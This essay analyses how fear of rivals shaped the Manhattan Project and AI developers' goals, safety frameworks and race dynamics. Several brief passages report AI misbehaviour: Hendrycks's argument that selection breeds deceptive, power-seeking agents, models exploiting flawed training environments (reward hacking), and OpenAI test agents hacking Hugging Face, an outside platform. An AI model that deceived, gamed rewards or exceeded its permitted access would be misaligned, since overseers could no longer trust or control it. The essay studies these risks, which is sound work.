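The United States and Britain began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. Many of the first warnings came from scientists who had fled the Nazis. They knew their former colleagues' abilities and had strong personal reasons to fear what the regime would do with the weapon.

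Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Its scientists continued small-scale research but never built anything like the factories of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. After the war, Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who had led the scientific side of an intelligence mission into Germany, told the Senate that leading German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away", as *Time* reported.

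The Allies took about two years to find this out. Preston (2017) describes how they pieced together fragments from many sources and prepared for the worst case because they were uncertain. They may have missed a chance to learn sooner. In *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, the physicist Harry Lustig examined a claim that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British intelligence, reported the German decision at the time. Lustig calls the evidence for this understandably thin. Even if Rosbaud did report it, one spy's word would hardly have justified stopping the preparations, because the Germans could have changed their minds or deceived him.

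The forecast was wrong, but acting on it was defensible. A government that sees a one in five chance of facing an atomic bomb without having one of its own should probably prepare, even though the preparation will most likely prove unnecessary. Unlike the missile gap, this fear had little to do with budgets at first, since the people who raised it had no large programme to protect. By 1944 there was a programme employing more than 100,000 people, and its leaders would have struggled to justify to Congress the money spent on an unfinished weapon.

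In November 1944 Goudsmit's team captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced him Germany was not close to having a bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left the project's bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of the year. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, many because they wanted to end the war with Japan and some because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Officials were also thinking about relations with the Soviet Union. The project's purpose had begun to widen by May 1943, when the committee in charge discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet.

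People remember these two cases because they were expensive mistakes, so the cases don't show how often forecasts of rivals are wrong, or that such forecasts usually exaggerate. In September 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier.

### Means and goals

Expected rivals led airlines to change their fares, and probably also the seats they offered. They also helped to change work in the iron mines, though the forecast there coincided with a real loss. Governments spent heavily in response to expected rivals, even when the rival was much weaker than they thought. These cases support one part of Dafoe's argument, that organisations can respond to competition before it harms them.

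These cases offer much less support for the claim that competition changes what organisations ultimately want. An airline that cuts fares to keep Southwest away wanted profit before and still wants it. The mine owners also wanted profit, and the miners wanted secure jobs, so both had reasons to give up the old work rules without coming to value anything new. The Swedish parliament changed its mind about railways, but it had always wanted the country to be safe.

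The mines show that the new behaviour could last. In 1995, several years after the industry had pushed the Brazilians out, output per hour in the Minnesota pellet mines was still more than twice its 1980 level. Managers and workers may have come to care more about efficiency. But they also knew that foreign ore could come back if they relaxed, and continuing to fear this would have had the same effect.

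The Manhattan Project came closer than the other cases to changing its goal. It began as protection against Germany, and it continued after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb. Like the monastery's brewery, it had by then acquired a staff, a budget and people who believed in it. But the United States was still at war, and officials could see the bomb as a way to win and later to keep the country secure, although they no longer had the same enemy in mind.

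A researcher looking for a change in an organisation's ultimate goals would have to compare what it was willing to give up before anyone expected a rival with what it was willing to give up once the danger had clearly passed. The airline, mining and technology studies measured fares, output and adoption, which can't show whether ultimate goals changed.

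## How expected rivalry has shaped AI developers' goals

The companies that build the most capable AI models have often explained, sometimes in private, why they want to be first. Several give much the same reason, which is that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, so careful people had better build it before careless ones do. Such an explanation shows that someone had a forecast about rivals and found it persuasive. But expected rivalry caused the company's goal only if the company would have wanted something else without the forecast, and the explanation doesn't show that.

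### The founding of OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He suggested it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose results would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The two men and several researchers announced OpenAI that December. The email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, is the first in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

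Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, in 2014. OpenAI, then, had a competitive aim from the start, unlike the monastery that took up brewing. Its founders had other aims too. Altman wanted AI to empower individuals, called safety a "first-class requirement", and planned to make researchers' pay independent of what they built.

Competition first affected recruitment. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, which soon raised its founding staff's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI received less than $150 million in donations during its years as a nonprofit, so the $1 billion figure served more to impress recruits than to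 fund their salaries.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of succeeding would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This rule is reasonable for one cautious person, but it can drive a race if everyone follows it. Suppose two laboratories each believe the other is spending a fifth more than it is, and each raises its own spending to match. After four rounds, both are spending about twice as much as when they started, though neither has learned anything new about the other.

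In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they needed far more computing power. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote that the smallest cluster of machines that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wrote that to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), OpenAI needed to have the best results every year, increase its graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, and gain an overwhelming advantage in hardware. A charity could hardly raise enough money for this. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment and pay limited profits.

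On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, agreed and set out a path from nonprofit to for-profit to a government project at some unknown date. But according to Brockman's notes, Musk had said at a meeting eight days earlier that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. China therefore strengthened a case the founders were already making. OpenAI (2024) released these messages to defend itself against Musk.

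The emails are better evidence than memoirs because the founders wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. They still need some caution because both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish the messages that helped them, and Altman was trying to win Musk's support in 2015. Even so, they are good evidence that a forecast about Google helped to create OpenAI, and that the expected cost of keeping up helped to change its legal form. In Sutskever's list, having the best results was still a means to building AGI safely, but the emails can't show whether it later became an end in itself.

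### "Better us than them"

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has given two main reasons for building frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. One is that safety researchers need to work on such models. The other, close to Altman's 2015 argument, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the front. Only the second reason depends on a forecast about rivals.

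In 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic was describing competitive selection that had not yet happened. But it was also asking for money, and investors tend to pay more for a stake in a company when they expect only a few competitors to succeed.

Dafoe made a similar choice. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, where his team's work led to the company's safety framework. He told 80,000 Hours that much depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals at pivotal moments in history, and that he wanted to help leaders who were careful and competent. This is consistent with his theory, which is mainly about the long run, but it limits how far the theory applies here. "Better us than them" makes sense only if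 competition leaves the leading developer some freedom to behave differently from the others.

Google has also cited competition when loosening a restriction. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It dropped the list on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI.

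The order of events suggests other explanations. OpenAI had removed its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to American defence agencies that November. Google may have feared losing to China, as the executives implied, but it would have made the same announcement if it had noticed competitors winning contracts it had ruled out, or had found that its old list no longer looked normal.

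### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising to pause development if its models were about to become dangerous in some specified way before it had safeguards to match. At various times, all three leading American developers have made part of their framework depend on what other developers do.

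| Date | Developer | Condition about rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | It may loosen its own restrictions |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its required safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Others in the field don't adopt similar measures | It may not adopt its own recommended measures |
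| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its requirements |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It has a clear lead, or all its leading rivals have strong safeguards | It will delay development if it needs to |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause grew. The 2023 version covered only emergencies. A footnote in the October 2024 version widened the exception, and it was still there in May 2025. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer was already creating a serious risk, it would add little to that risk itself, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

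This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad outcome for everyone. If five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can call its own share small, but together they add five points.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version replaced that scoring system and added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism. It requires OpenAI to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework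 was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released something. Anthropic's footnote required only a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. Google DeepMind's wording, since revised, was the loosest because it named no particular event. Each company wrote its clause in anticipation of what a rival might do.

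### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and made the condition about rivals, previously in a footnote, central to the policy. The company now says it will maintain some safeguards whatever other developers do. It recommends stronger ones for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model. It no longer promises to pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptably low.

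Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy has a different starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are careful. The difference is greatest when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because it then has no grounds for raising its safeguards, whereas under the old policy it would have had no grounds for lowering them.

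The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have an extremely capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second condition is hard to meet. If five competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to make that argument, the chance that all five could is only 33 per cent. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to.

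Anthropic's justification is the clearest statement of vicarious selection in these documents. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, in a remark Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

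Other reasons contributed to the change. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the American political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been so burdensome that the policy put pressure on the people assessing the risk. In the terms of earlier sections, the company's stand-in for danger was starting to reflect the consequences of that declaration.

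Rivalry is also harder to treat as a new cause because Karnofsky had worked on the original idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and METR's first article on it already suggested that developers could keep going if others rushed ahead. The forecast about rivals was therefore at least as old as the policy. By 2026, the sacrifice likely to be needed to keep the promise had changed. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Expected rivalry helps to explain why Anthropic was unwilling to make that sacrifice alone, but the fact that it might soon have to make it better explains the timing.

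Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, think it is better for the company to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise it would have broken. That is a fair defence of the announcement, but it is less reassuring about the original promise, which many people took to be binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

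Outsiders could at least check one prediction that follows from the new policy. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and then slowed down to improve its safeguards, that would be good evidence that competition had kept it from doing so earlier. If it continued at the same speed, being ahead would look more like a goal. However, Anthropic itself will judge whether it has a clear lead, and a company that doesn't want to slow down can usually point to a rival that might be close.

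### Promises kept at a cost

Developers have sometimes kept a restriction that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back from the public, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won much of the consumer market. Anthropic gave up a chance at that market by waiting, though nobody knows whether Claude would have done as well.

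In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. The protections included filters that sometimes block harmless requests, and the accompanying security standard called for roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked convincing evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic's policy had therefore required it to guard against a danger it couldn't confirm. Anthropic said the burden was reasonable, which may be why it kept this commitment but not its promise to pause.

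In 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing project worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. It also lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it may not have given up much by withdrawing.

The clearest case came in February 2026, in the same week as Anthropic's new framework, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. Anthropic could see that a rival was ready to take the business but didn't change its position. This is good evidence that its leaders' values can withstand commercial pressure, although the refusal may also have helped it attract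 employees and customers who shared those values.

OpenAI has also written about holding back. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's framework. OpenAI linked this evidence and a recent security incident to more urgent work on monitoring and containing its models. Such statements are weaker evidence than a delay whose length and cost outsiders can measure.

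### Spending ahead of revenue

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases lasting up to 30 years and some things unrelated to AI, so it isn't comparable with a single year's revenue. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

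This seems to fit Dafoe's theory, since companies are paying now to avoid losing later. But a company that simply expected AI to be very profitable would also spend heavily before the revenue arrived.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $15 billion if demand for AI grows quickly, and nothing if it doesn't. A company that thinks rapid growth has a 60 per cent chance expects to get back $9 billion, so it wouldn't build the data centre for the revenue alone. It would build if it also expected to lose $2 billion of its existing business to a rival by not building, because losing $1 billion is better than losing $2 billion. A more optimistic company that puts the chance at 80 per cent expects to get back $12 billion, and would build even if it had no rivals. An outsider who saw only the two data centres couldn't tell which company had built because of a rival.

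Executives' public statements rarely show whether they are investing out of fear of rivals or because they expect the market to grow. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He could have meant that Google would lose customers to a rival or that it would miss a growing market. The estimates his company made before deciding would be more useful evidence, particularly if they included a case in which rivals didn't invest. If a company cut its plans after a competitor dropped out, fear of that competitor was probably part of the reason for the original plans.

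### How governments describe the competition

American policy documents describe AI as a contest to win. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration's action plan that July was titled *Winning the Race* and compared the effort to the space race.

The Chinese government has also written about competition, though with more emphasis on industry. In its 2017 plan, the subject of the article Musk forwarded, it called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025 it proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The next month it launched an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through manufacturing, science, health care and public services, with targets for how widely people and businesses should be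 using it by 2027 and 2030. Both governments say they must not fall behind, but they don't clearly say that they are pursuing the same goal.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a structural explanation much like Waltz's. They argue that because no higher authority protects states, states must rely on their own strength, and so compete for security rather than dominance. Yet they also write that governments see AI as a means to military dominance. Both claims can be true if states seek dominance in order to be safe. But a government that wanted dominance for its own sake would give the same speeches and fund the same projects, so we can't tell from the wording of official plans which motive a government has.

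Warnings about falling behind an adversary persuade voters, so companies that want cheaper energy, fewer rules or government contracts have good reason to talk about China. During its legal dispute with Musk, for example, OpenAI said it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. The claim may be sincere, but it was also useful to an American company that was asking a court not to restrict it.

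### The dispute over race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has criticised this way of talking for years. In 2018 he and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that the rhetoric of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he examined the claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing that goal with anything like the urgency American commentators described, and warned that the claim could become self-fulfilling.

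If he is right, the United States has a bad vicarious selector. American leaders would be choosing policies to counter an opponent they had partly imagined, as they did when they feared a missile gap. China might then speed up in response, and Americans would take this as confirmation of their fears.

The best reply holds whatever the Chinese government intends. A country that builds very capable AI to run its factories and hospitals will also be able to use it for cyberattacks and weapons, and intentions can change faster than data centres can be built. Some Chinese companies are also openly pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as his company's aim, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named it as a main objective. On this view, if the American government waited for an official Chinese plan to build superintelligence, the plan might appear too late or never.

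That is a good argument for watching China closely and keeping some advantage. It is a weaker argument for speed regardless of risk, because the right level of risk depends on how close the rival is and what it would do with a lead. A government whose opponent mainly wants better factories can spend more time on safety than one whose opponent is months away from a decisive weapon. Ó hÉigeartaigh's central criticism therefore still holds. The two countries are plainly competing over AI, but that alone doesn't show that they are in a race to superintelligence whose winner will dominate.

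### Mission, profit, status and imitation

Mission is the hardest of the other possible motives to separate from rivalry, because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic built a forecast about rivals into their missions. Someone who sincerely wants AI to go well, and who believes that others will build it badly, has a reason to race. If that belief is wrong, pursuing the mission will do harm. The belief is also flattering, since it implies that the person who holds it should be in charge. Musk believed that Google would build AI badly, OpenAI's leaders came to believe the same of Musk, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to do things their own way.

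Profit explains Google's behaviour more easily than OpenAI's early years, when researchers accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere. Profit became a stronger motive at OpenAI once employees held valuable shares and investors expected a return. Status mattered from the beginning. In 2016 Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show talented people that OpenAI was "for real". But prestige attracts researchers, who produce better models, so a company that seeks status may also be preparing to compete.

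There is clearer evidence of imitation, particularly in the safety frameworks. Eleven other companies had published one by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so within months of Anthropic. Those three also added or widened their clauses about rivals between October 2024 and April 2025. They may all have foreseen the same danger, and may also have read the same advice, since METR had recommended such a clause in 2023. Shared advice would fit the pattern DiMaggio and Powell described, in which organisations in one field grow alike because they listen to the same professionals.

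Developers have had chances to support rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves. In 2015 Altman wrote that the laboratory that became OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill that would have required every large developer doing business in the state to adopt safety plans. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after it was amended. OpenAI's argument was respectable, and a Californian law would not have bound a laboratory in Beijing. Still, a company that regretted having to race against other American developers had some reason to welcome the bill.

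The closest thing to a test of changing the leader while the competition stays the same came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board soon appointed Emmett Shear, who had publicly argued for slowing AI development, as interim chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board reinstated Altman within five days. This looks like Pettit's virtual selection, in which pressure becomes visible only when someone disturbs the usual course. The employees' threat would have been much weaker without a large competitor ready to hire them. But many of them were loyal to Altman or were about to sell shares at a high price, and the board had not dismissed him for moving too fast. Shear also left before anyone could see whether he would have slowed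 OpenAI down.

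## What race models and experiments imply for AI developers

Nobody can rerun the history of OpenAI without Google, so company records can't show how much difference a rival made. In a mathematical model or a laboratory game, researchers can change one feature of a race and hold the rest fixed. But both leave out most of what goes on inside a real company, which limits how far their results apply.

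### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out one of the first formal models of a race to build powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster.

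Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Each extra win is worth the chance that the team's AI works, which equals its safety level. But the cut also adds danger in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its overall chance of winning safely by 0.5 percentage points. The gain equals the loss when safety is 0.75, because 0.67 × 0.75 is 0.5. Both teams therefore choose 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent, although both would be better off if neither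 had cut its safety.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it does best to set its safety at half its capability. A weak team seldom wins, so it loses little by taking risks. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety of only 0.75, because weaker teams that take more risks are close behind it. The winner's capability is 1 on average, so its safety averages 0.5 and the average chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

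If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A team with a capability of 1.2 that faces a rival with 1.0 must hold its safety level to 0.2 to be sure of winning, because at any higher level the rival could win by dropping nearly all its precautions. The chance of disaster in that race is 80 per cent. A lead of 1 or more would allow complete safety, but such leads are rare, and the chance of disaster averages 52 per cent over all possible pairs.

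The same formulas show what happens with less enmity or more teams.

| Chance of disaster when µ is 1.5 | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity helps a lot in every column. Ignorance helps much less when there are five teams, because each team then has a small chance of winning and little to lose by gambling. With an enmity of 0.5, teams that know everything are slightly safer than teams that know only about themselves, so more information doesn't always increase the danger.

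This result depends on how little the teams can do with what they learn. Each team can only adjust its own safety, and only once. The teams can't make an agreement, answer to a regulator or show each other their precautions. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about publishing capabilities, but not about letting outsiders check safeguards. An enmity of 1 is extreme, since few people at one laboratory would consider a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a catastrophe.

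### An experiment with paying players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a longer race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one anonymous competitor, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development.

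Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

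The winner, but not the losers, could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the groups at 60 and 90 per cent, and found no difference. The group at 10 per cent, which they added later, had a higher rate that was just statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once they allowed for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. People who had picked riskier gambles beforehand were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

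The game, like the model, rewards a player for being slightly less safe than the other, which may explain why people took such chances even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe get 68 each before any setback, which leaves an average of 61 at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. But even at 90 per cent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against someone who never does wins the whole prize with a 10 per cent risk of setback, and can expect about 99 points.

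The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a participant did next. If a participant had just chosen Safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either option, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised their chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 per cent to about 65 per cent.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The increase was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly less likely to repeat it when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

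### From players to companies

The experiment shows that ordinary people will take risks in a race even if they have no special taste for risk. It can't show how much of their risk-taking came from competition, because every participant had a rival. To measure that, the researchers would need a group that developed the technology alone.

Most of the measured responses were also reactions to something a rival had already done. The first round comes closer to vicarious selection, since participants had not yet seen the opponent move and had only their expectations to go on. But some may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more whatever the opponent did.

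Companies could be more careful than the participants, because they have lawyers, regulators and customers, can take months over a decision, and risk much more than a few pounds. But they could also be less careful, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company that built it, whereas a participant who took a risk could lose only their own earnings.

### Selection among AI systems

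Competition between developers affects which companies survive and what they want. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a different process, in which AI systems vary and people copy the more successful ones. Hendrycks imagines businesses that give their AI agents goals and limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous business changes this limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options and sometimes gets better results, so other businesses copy it. Hendrycks expects many rounds of this to produce agents that deceive people and seek power, even if no developer intended this.

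The two processes can occur separately. A developer with no rivals would still keep the models that did well in its tests and discard the rest, so it could select for bad behaviour by using bad tests. Modern models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Each environment is a vicarious selector for useful behaviour, and a model can score well in a flawed one by exploiting the flaw. Conversely, a race could lead a company to release a model too early even if nothing had selected that model for selfishness.

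Hendrycks's forecast depends on how well people can see what they are choosing. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and customers will likewise avoid deceptive agents if they can recognise them. If they can recognise only clumsy deception, they will end up with agents that deceive skilfully. Competition between companies makes that more likely if it leaves less time for testing. An agreement between companies can allow more time, but someone also has to design tests that detect skilful deception.

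### How safety can fall before anyone loses

In the race model, both teams cut back on safety before either has won or lost anything, because of what each expects the other to do.

One careful team can still make disaster less likely. If one of the two teams always insists on complete safety, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the other team's best response is to cut its safety only to about 0.9. The chance of disaster falls from 25 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent, and the careful team still wins 44 per cent of the time. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 52 per cent to 19 per cent, but the careful team wins only one race in 18.

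One leader therefore has more influence in the model than a purely structural theory would suggest. But the model leaves out investors, who in a real company could predict that a careful leader will probably lose. If they replace her or refuse to fund her, competition has removed a cautious leader without her company losing any customers. For the same reason, replacing one reckless chief executive may change little if the people who choose the successor make the same prediction.

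Better information about rivals can make a company more or less careful. A company that wants three months for safety tests can take them without losing its lead if its nearest rival is six months behind. If it wrongly believes the rival is only two months behind, it may skip the tests, and correcting the mistake would help. If the rival really is two months behind, accurate information would confirm the company's fear. If the company had thought its lead was longer than it was, accurate information could make it less careful.

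In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that much of the pressure from China was imagined in this sense. It estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and that safety measures would use up only a small part of that lead. That is a strong reply to someone who says that competition with China leaves no time for a few weeks of testing. The argument is much weaker for an American company whose closest rival is also American, because a few weeks may matter in that race.

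### Limits that developers would share

In September 2026 the heads of several rival laboratories said publicly that they wanted to go more slowly. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported Altman as saying that companies need not wait for an exemption to start reassuring the public.

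On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the first joint commitment, an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord created no legal duty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". The accord could help companies believe each other's safety claims, but a company that ignored it would keep whatever advantage it gained.

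Altman and Brockman made a stricter proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were following similar standards.

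In the race model, a rule requiring both teams to keep their safety at 0.9 or above would limit the chance of disaster to at most 10 per cent, whatever the teams knew or feared about each other. The rule works only if everyone can tell when a team has broken it.

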